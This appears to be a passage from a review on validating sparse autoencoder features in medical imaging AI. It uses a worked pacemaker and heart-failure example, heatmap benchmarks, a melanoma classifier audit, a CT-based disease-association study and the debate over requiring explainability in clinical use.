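Most people can check a feature for Arabic script by looking at a few examples, but checking one for interstitial lung disease takes a specialist. Medical studies have mostly used other models instead of specialists. In the MAIRA-2, MedSAE and CT and MRI studies, the model that wrote the names also tested them. Wesp and colleagues used separate requests for naming and judging, but two copies of the same model are still likely to misread the same images.

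This could go wrong with skin folds, which can look like the edge of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on a chest X-ray. Suppose a feature responds only to skin folds, and MedGemma labels it "pneumothorax". In a detection test with 30 active and 30 inactive images, MedGemma wrongly identifies a pneumothorax in 24 of the active images and three of the inactive ones, so the label scores 85%. If a radiologist took the same test and found no pneumothorax in the active images and one in the inactive images, the label would score 48%.

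Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to validate their features, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step. Pathology is somewhat ahead, since pathologists took part in both *Histoscope* and the Gleason study.

Checking MedSAE's 21 feature names on 60 images each would take 1,260 quick decisions, which two radiologists could split over a few sessions. SAE-Rad has 49,152 features, too many for radiologists to check in full. For larger dictionaries like this, a random sample of features would give a fair estimate of how many names are wrong, whereas checking only the best ones would not.

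### Where medicine has an advantage

Kantamneni and colleagues point out that nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against one. Medicine doesn't have such a list either, but it has much better evidence about what is in the input.

A chest X-ray model also covers a narrower subject than a general language model. It needs no features for legal citations or programming languages, and radiologists already have standard terms for most findings. The physics results suggest that an SAE trained on a narrow subject can represent that subject's rarer concepts better. But findings in a narrow field often occur together, which makes them harder to separate.

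Reports make it easy to find many hard negatives for testing a feature's name. Outlines of organs and lesions then show whether the feature is active in the right place. TotalSegmentator includes organ outlines for every scan, but Wesp and colleagues used them only to identify the organs in each slice.

Some medical data, such as Vilars and colleagues' gene measurements, don't depend on anyone's reading of the image. For chest X-rays, a CT scan from the same day could often show whether a small pneumothorax was there.

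Measurements like these would be a good way to test seed instability. Researchers could train ten SAEs with different random seeds on one pathology model, find the feature in each that best tracks the genes of a common cell type, and check whether these ten features are active on the same tiles. They could then repeat this with rarer cell types. If the features for common cells appeared consistently but those for rare cells didn't, a hospital would know to recheck the rare-cell features after each retraining.

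## Which clinical questions features can and cannot answer

Suppose a model estimates from a patient's chest X-ray a 0.62 chance of heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs. A researcher deletes the model's pacemaker feature, and the estimate falls to 0.41. These numbers are invented, but an SAE audit could easily produce a similar result.

The result shows that the estimate depends on the feature. That dependence isn't necessarily a mistake, because people with pacemakers do have heart failure more often. The result doesn't show whether this patient has heart failure. A hospital would need different evidence for each of these questions, and for whether the model will work elsewhere or help its doctors.

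### Does the model represent this finding?

To check that the feature represents pacemakers, researchers can test it on new X-rays, including some that show other implants. If it activates on 94 of 100 X-rays with pacemakers and on 5 of 100 with other devices, such as infusion ports, its name is fairly reliable. If it activated on 60 of the 100 X-rays with other devices, it would be a feature for implants in general, and deleting it would also remove information about those devices.

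Radiologists can see a pacemaker in an image, so there is little doubt about whether one is present. In *Beyond Explainability*, Khosravi calls this a unique opportunity for radiology because researchers can compare a feature with expert annotations.

The lack of a feature is much weaker evidence. In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings of abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from Stanford patients. They found no single feature for urinary protein, one of the two main measures of chronic kidney disease. Very high values were instead spread over four features that mostly tracked low blood albumin. Someone reading the feature names might wrongly conclude that the embeddings contained nothing about urinary protein.

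For a finding that researchers already have in mind, a linear probe is still the better test.

### Does the output depend on it?

Deleting the feature answers this question for one patient. The size of the effect is easier to interpret in odds, the probability of heart failure divided by the probability of not having it:

$$\frac{0.62/0.38}{0.41/0.59} \approx 2.35$$

The feature therefore multiplies this patient's odds by about 2.35. If the model ends in a logistic regression on the embedding, the feature multiplies the odds by the same factor for every patient in whom it is equally strong, but the change in probability depends on what the probability would be without it. For a patient who would otherwise have a 0.05 chance, the feature raises it only to 0.11. So a small change in probability doesn't mean that the model gives the pacemaker less weight.

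The usual problems with deletion apply here. Duplicate features may still contribute to the 0.41, and the deleted feature may also represent something else, such as heart size. As in the Gleason study, deleting other features of similar strength would show whether the fall is unusual.

Researchers could also use an image generator to remove the pacemaker from the X-ray and rerun the unchanged model. An estimate near 0.41 would support the feature's name. If the estimate fell only to 0.58, the feature would probably represent something else as well, assuming the edited image looked realistic.

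Khosravi describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on a language model. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain under her right ribs and raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom to check for. The model answered visual disturbances. When they suppressed its feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, the model instead proposed a bile-duct or gallbladder problem and suggested asking about appetite. This is good evidence that the first answer depended on the preeclampsia feature, but it can't show which question would have been best for the patient.

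### Heatmaps compared with features

Heatmaps, the more familiar way to explain an image model, highlight the parts of an image that seem to have affected a prediction. In the pacemaker example, a heatmap might highlight the heart. Because the pacemaker's wires run into the heart, a doctor couldn't tell whether the model responded to the wires or to the heart's size. A correctly named feature would distinguish the two.

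There is also good evidence that heatmaps often highlight the wrong place. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, built a benchmark from X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around findings. They asked six image-text models whether each finding was present, and kept a case only if it passed three tests:

1. The model answered correctly.
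2. Its answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from inside the box.
3. Its answer stayed the same when the editor changed the area outside the box.

In the remaining cases, the model's answer depended on the marked area. The researchers then compared the boxes with the areas highlighted by 11 existing methods and by their own method, MedFocus. These are some of the IoU scores, as percentages, for 1,880 cases in which the models answered without writing out their reasoning:

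| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| GradCAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention scored highest among the existing methods on two of the three datasets. However, its boxes covered at least 99.9% of the experts' boxes on average, and most of the area they covered was outside the experts' boxes. It was probably marking nearly the whole image, which anyone could do without an explanation method and get about the same score.

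MedFocus works more like feature deletion. It covers one anatomical region at a time, such as the left lung, measures how much less likely the original answer becomes, and reports the region with the largest effect. If no region lowers the answer's probability by more than 25%, it reports the whole image. MedFocus did best on ImaGenome, which also supplied its list of regions, so part of its advantage there may come from using similar boxes. On VinDr-CXR, it was only 1.3 points ahead of occlusion, an older method that covers small patches.

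The benchmark can't show whether any method would reveal a shortcut. If a model relied on a pacemaker outside the box, the second or third test would usually exclude that case. Xiong and colleagues didn't test SAE features, so the poor results for heatmaps don't mean features do better. The mammography features in Nakka's study also matched radiologists' boxes poorly.

Khosravi points out that heatmaps can look as convincing for a model with random weights as for a trained one. Heap and colleagues found much the same problem with the names given to SAE features in language models, so researchers who replace heatmaps with features still need to compare their results with those from a model with random weights.

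### Is that dependence a mistake?

The best test is to compare the model's predictions with actual diagnoses, separately for patients with and without pacemakers. Suppose we test two models, A and B, on 1,000 patients. Both give our patient a 0.62 chance of heart failure, and removing the pacemaker feature lowers both estimates to 0.41.

| | With pacemaker | Without pacemaker |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 800 |
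| Patients with heart failure | 100 (50%) | 80 (10%) |
| Average prediction, model A | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average prediction, model B | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| AUROC within the group, model A | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| AUROC within the group, model B | 0.61 | 0.80 |

Both models predict an average risk of 0.18 across all 1,000 patients, which is the actual rate. Model A's average prediction is also correct both for patients with pacemakers and for those without, so its use of the pacemaker seems justified. Model B overestimates heart failure among pacemaker patients (132 predicted cases, 100 actual) and underestimates it among the others (48 predicted, 80 actual). It gives the pacemaker too much weight and poorly distinguishes the pacemaker patients who have heart failure from those who don't.

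As with chest drains, a single AUROC for all the patients could hide this. A classifier that detected only pacemakers would score 0.72.

Comparing predicted with actual risk would be more useful than comparing how many cases each model detects at a fixed threshold, especially if researchers also check the patients whose predictions are close to 0.62. At a fixed threshold, even an ideal model would flag more of the pacemaker patients, because more of them have heart failure. It would then detect more true cases in that group and also raise more false alarms.

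The test needs enough patients with pacemakers. With 200, the standard error of the 50% figure is about 3.5 percentage points, so model B's 16-point error is clearly more than chance. With only 20, the standard error would be 11 points, and the same error could easily be due to chance.

How doctors use the prediction also affects whether the dependence is acceptable. A doctor who already knows about the pacemaker might raise their estimate because of it and then raise it again because of the model's 0.62, counting the same evidence twice. Dependence on a chest drain is a clearer problem, because the drain usually appears only after someone has found and treated the collapsed lung.

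In their data, Holland and colleagues excluded a pacemaker feature from the features they compared with published disease markers, because it mainly reflected how much care a patient had received. Their choice was reasonable for research on early signs of disease, but a hospital trying to predict readmissions might keep the feature.

Deleting the pacemaker feature wouldn't be a good way to correct model B. The model learned its other weights while that feature was available, so there's no reason to expect 0.41 to be the right estimate without it.

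### An audit of a melanoma classifier

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) ran into the same difficulty in a real audit. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, they studied a network trained to recognize melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in close-up photographs. They examined the 512 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer rather than SAE features, although they say SemanticLens could also be applied to SAE features.

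For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most, crops them to the relevant part, and averages their embeddings in an image-text model trained on skin lesions. It then compares this average, θ, with the text embedding c of each concept on a list, using cosine similarity:

$$a = \max_{c}\,\big\{\cos(c, \theta) - \cos(c_0, \theta)\big\}$$

Here c₀ is the embedding of an empty description. If a neuron has a similarity of 0.31 to "ruler" and 0.24 to the empty description, its score for "ruler" is 0.07. Unlike MedConcept, this method leaves a neuron unnamed if no description matches it better than the empty one.

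The researchers listed concepts that dermatologists use, such as a ragged border or a blue-white veil, and concepts that shouldn't matter, such as hairs, plasters and rulers. They found neurons for both kinds and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the predictions. Red skin and blue plasters counted strongly toward "not melanoma", while rulers counted slightly more toward melanoma. A model like this might miss a melanoma because there is a plaster next to it.

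Dreyer and colleagues tried two ways to correct the model. In one, they removed the 40 neurons linked to these irrelevant concepts. In the other, they removed the affected photographs from the training data, added artificial plasters, rulers and other artefacts to random images, and retrained the model. Both methods slightly improved accuracy on photographs without such artefacts, for example from 71.4% to 72.8% for melanoma.

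The researchers then added rulers, plasters or a red tint to the test images. Removing the 40 neurons had barely reduced the model's sensitivity to these artefacts, and a red tint still lowered its accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%. Only retraining helped much, so those neurons didn't contain all the information about the artefacts.

The red tint's effect is also odd. If the model treats red skin as evidence against melanoma, adding red should have helped it classify the non-melanoma images correctly. The tint may also have changed the color of the lesions, and lesion color is a legitimate sign of melanoma. The researchers used the neurons to decide what to test, but the neurons didn't predict the result very well.

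### Is the output right for this patient?

Analyzing features cannot show whether a patient has a disease, because that requires information about the patient that doesn't come from the model. To check for heart failure, doctors usually use an ultrasound scan of the heart and a blood test for NT-proBNP, a substance that rises when the heart is under strain.

Suppose the blood test detects 95% of patients with heart failure and is correctly negative in 60% of those without it (these figures are also invented). A negative result multiplies the odds of heart failure by 0.05/0.60, or about 0.083, which would lower the estimate of 0.62 to about 0.12 and the estimate of 0.41 to about 0.05. A negative result would therefore matter much more than the choice of starting estimate. After a positive result, the estimates would be 0.79 and 0.62, so the choice would still matter.

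Metzger and colleagues also use heart failure as an example, imagining a language model that suggests this diagnosis while its features for fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart are active. They say the output becomes more meaningful if features for raised NT-proBNP and a weak heartbeat on ultrasound are also active. That is true only if those features reflect real results in the patient's record. A doctor should check the record directly, because a feature might be active when the record merely mentions the test.

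Features can still give a doctor reason to doubt a prediction. If nearly all of the 0.62 came from the pacemaker and text printed on the image, it would make sense to order an ultrasound before relying on the prediction. If it came from fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, the prediction would be more plausible but could still be wrong.

### Will the model work at another hospital?

Model A gave the pacemaker the right weight at the first hospital. Suppose a second hospital implants many pacemakers in people with slow heart rhythms but otherwise healthy hearts, so only 20% of its pacemaker patients have heart failure. Model A could detect every pacemaker and still predict an average risk of 0.50 for these patients. It would then be giving the pacemaker too much weight, although neither the model nor the feature had changed.

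Monitoring the features could give an early warning. If the pacemaker feature was active in 40% of patients at the second hospital and only 20% at the first, staff would have reason to think that the patients were different. Equipment can also change a feature's activity, as the scanners did in the pathology studies. Staff would still need diagnoses to find out how many pacemaker patients had heart failure.

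Even a failure at a second hospital can be hard to interpret. Holland and colleagues found a feature in radiology reports for cancer that had spread. At Stanford, it was associated with 32 later diagnoses. Of these associations, 26 also appeared at a community hospital, but none did at the Mayo Clinic. The researchers think the likely reason is that the hospitals record diagnosis codes differently. If so, the feature may have worked equally well at all three, and the difference was in the records used to test it.

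### Does showing features to clinicians improve their decisions?

Researchers could answer this by randomly assigning doctors to see either the model's prediction alone or the prediction with its most important features. The cases should include many in which the model is wrong. Here are invented results for 100 patients:

| | Correct with prediction only | Correct with prediction and features |
|---|---|---|
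| Model right (70 patients) | 64 | 68 |
| Model wrong (30 patients) | 16 | 9 |
| All patients | 80 | 77 |

The doctors who saw the features agreed with the model in 89 cases, compared with 78 for the other group. Judged only by trust or agreement, the features would seem successful, even though the doctors who saw them made more mistakes. "Pacemaker" sounds like a good reason to suspect heart failure, so it might persuade a doctor to accept a wrong prediction. Researchers could show a third group plausible features chosen at random. If those doctors changed their decisions just as often, they would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

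None of the medical SAE studies covered here ran such a test. The radiologist in the SAE-Rad study edited finished reports, so the study doesn't show whether seeing the features would have helped.

Evidence on other kinds of explanation gives little reason to assume a benefit. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of clinical decision support, cites experimental evidence that explanations might not make users more likely to follow a system's predictions and might even make wrong predictions harder to recognize. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) concluded that evidence of practical usefulness was still lacking.

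Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) say in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* that explainable AI has already improved doctors' ability to diagnose disease. Their example is a simple stroke model that was as accurate as more complex ones. Its accuracy is a good reason to consider simple models, but it doesn't show that doctors made better decisions.

### Features as research hypotheses

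Features may be more useful to researchers looking for early signs of disease. In *Glyph*, Holland and colleagues tested whether features could predict diagnoses that patients received one to four years after an abdominal CT scan. They compared each of the SAEs' 4,285 usable features with each of 141 diagnoses, for a total of 604,185 combinations.

With that many tests, some strong associations would appear by chance. The researchers therefore divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests and accepted only p-values of 8.28 × 10⁻⁸ or less. This left 4,463 associations involving 397 features. Of these associations, 69.3% appeared again in held-out Stanford patients and 74.3% at a community hospital. At the Mayo Clinic, 54.7% of those the researchers could test appeared again.

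Many of these associations were already known, which is encouraging. For example, a feature for a scarred liver and enlarged veins predicted liver cancer in all four groups of patients. At Stanford, the odds of liver cancer were 2.45 times as high for each standard deviation increase in the feature, which would raise a 1% risk to about 2.4%.

An association can appear at every hospital and still be due to a confounder. Fluid in the abdomen may predict liver cancer simply because a scarred liver causes both. To reduce this problem, the researchers fitted a model of the form

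$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(Y = 1 \mid T, W) = \theta T + r(W)$$

where Y is the later diagnosis, T is the feature's strength, and W contains patient characteristics such as age and smoking, along with up to ten other features. The function r can take a complicated shape, and exp(θ) is the feature's odds ratio after adjustment. Only 1,198 of the 4,463 associations (26.8%) remained significant. The feature for fluid in the abdomen lost 54 of its 68.

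One image feature, I87, predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, and 52 of these associations remained after adjustment. It seems to involve the liver and bile ducts and is more common in people who have had their gallbladder removed, but the researchers couldn't fully explain it. They suggest it might be a previously undescribed sign of disease. It could also reflect some aspect of general ill health or medical treatment that the adjustment missed.

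The results have other weaknesses. The researchers treated each scan as independent, even though some patients had several (the Mayo Clinic data had 14,199 scans from 6,085 patients), which makes the p-values too small. The diagnoses came from hospital codes, so some diseases may have existed before the scan but not been recorded. The adjusted results also depended on a correlation threshold that the researchers chose by judgment.

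A feature can remain associated with an outcome after adjustment without improving predictions. A group of image features for hardened arteries remained associated with later dementia, but adding ten features to markers from published studies changed the AUROC for dementia only from 0.871 to 0.870. For heart failure with preserved ejection fraction, the AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.854.

To confirm a hypothesis about I87, radiologists would first have to work out what I87 looks like and show that they can identify it consistently in new scans. Researchers would then need to follow new patients over time, using a definition of I87 and diagnostic criteria fixed in advance. Holland and colleagues also call for prospective studies to validate the outcomes. If the association held up, I87 could help identify people at high risk.

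To show that whatever I87 represents causes disease, researchers would need further evidence, ideally from an experiment that changes it. A feature that detects pacemakers might predict death very well, but removing the pacemakers wouldn't prevent those deaths. Before hospitals used I87 for screening, a trial would need to show that acting on it improves patients' health.

### Explanation or validation?

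Researchers disagree about whether hospitals should require explanations. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients. They recommend testing models thoroughly inside and outside the hospital where they were developed, and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* gives a similar warning about explanations added to a black-box model after training.

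*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, warns that many explanation methods risk adding a further layer of uncertainty. This criticism applies to an SAE, which is also added after training. One advantage of an SAE is that researchers can delete a feature and test whether the prediction depends on it.

Metzger and colleagues say that better interpretability through SAEs may be essential for using language models safely in medicine. Dreyer and colleagues compare AI with aircraft, whose engineers know what each part does and can check it. They would like the same for AI, but current SAEs are far from providing it.

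Cinà and colleagues give the most detailed reply to the critics. They agree that explanations can't replace clinical testing, but argue that testing alone isn't enough, because trials often include unrepresentative patients and become outdated. They add that explanations help developers reject implausible models before a trial begins. Critics point out that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. Cinà and colleagues respond that an AI system is more like an X-ray machine, which only people who understand its possible failures may operate.

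They also discuss the claim by Ghassemi and colleagues that explanations may work for a model's general behavior but not for individual patients. They accept much of this for images, because a highlighted area doesn't show what the model recognized there. But they think explanations can work for medical records, where an entry such as a glucose level has a clear meaning. SAE features fall in between. A feature labeled "pacemaker" is as easy to understand as a glucose level, but the label is a hypothesis that may be wrong, not a measurement.

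The strongest argument for looking inside a model is that testing finds only the problems people think to look for. A hospital would miss model B's error unless it tested pacemaker patients separately. A radiologist found the chest drain problem by noticing a pattern in the model's mistakes. People could use a list of features to find more groups to test, but they would still need the patients' actual diagnoses to tell whether the model has a problem with any of them.

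This supports using features in audits, but it doesn't justify requiring them. None of the medical SAE studies shows that features reveal harmful errors that careful testing of patient groups would miss. A requirement could also keep a well-tested model out of use while allowing a worse one with convincing explanations. Ghassemi herself seems to support the more limited use. *Trust and accuracy*, a Schwartz Reisman Institute article about one of her talks, says explanations should help people monitor AI systems for flaws and biases.

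Regulators don't require SAE features or any other specific method. In the US, the FDA asks for evidence that a medical device is safe and effective for its intended use, often through comparison with a device already on the market. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* reports that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA has cleared or approved use black-box models. In the EU, AI medical devices must meet the Medical Device Regulation, and Cinà and colleagues note that European rules also cover how users are trained. Once its rules for high-risk systems apply, the AI Act will also require these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it properly. Cinà and colleagues suggest that guidelines should let developers choose an explanation method but make them justify the choice.
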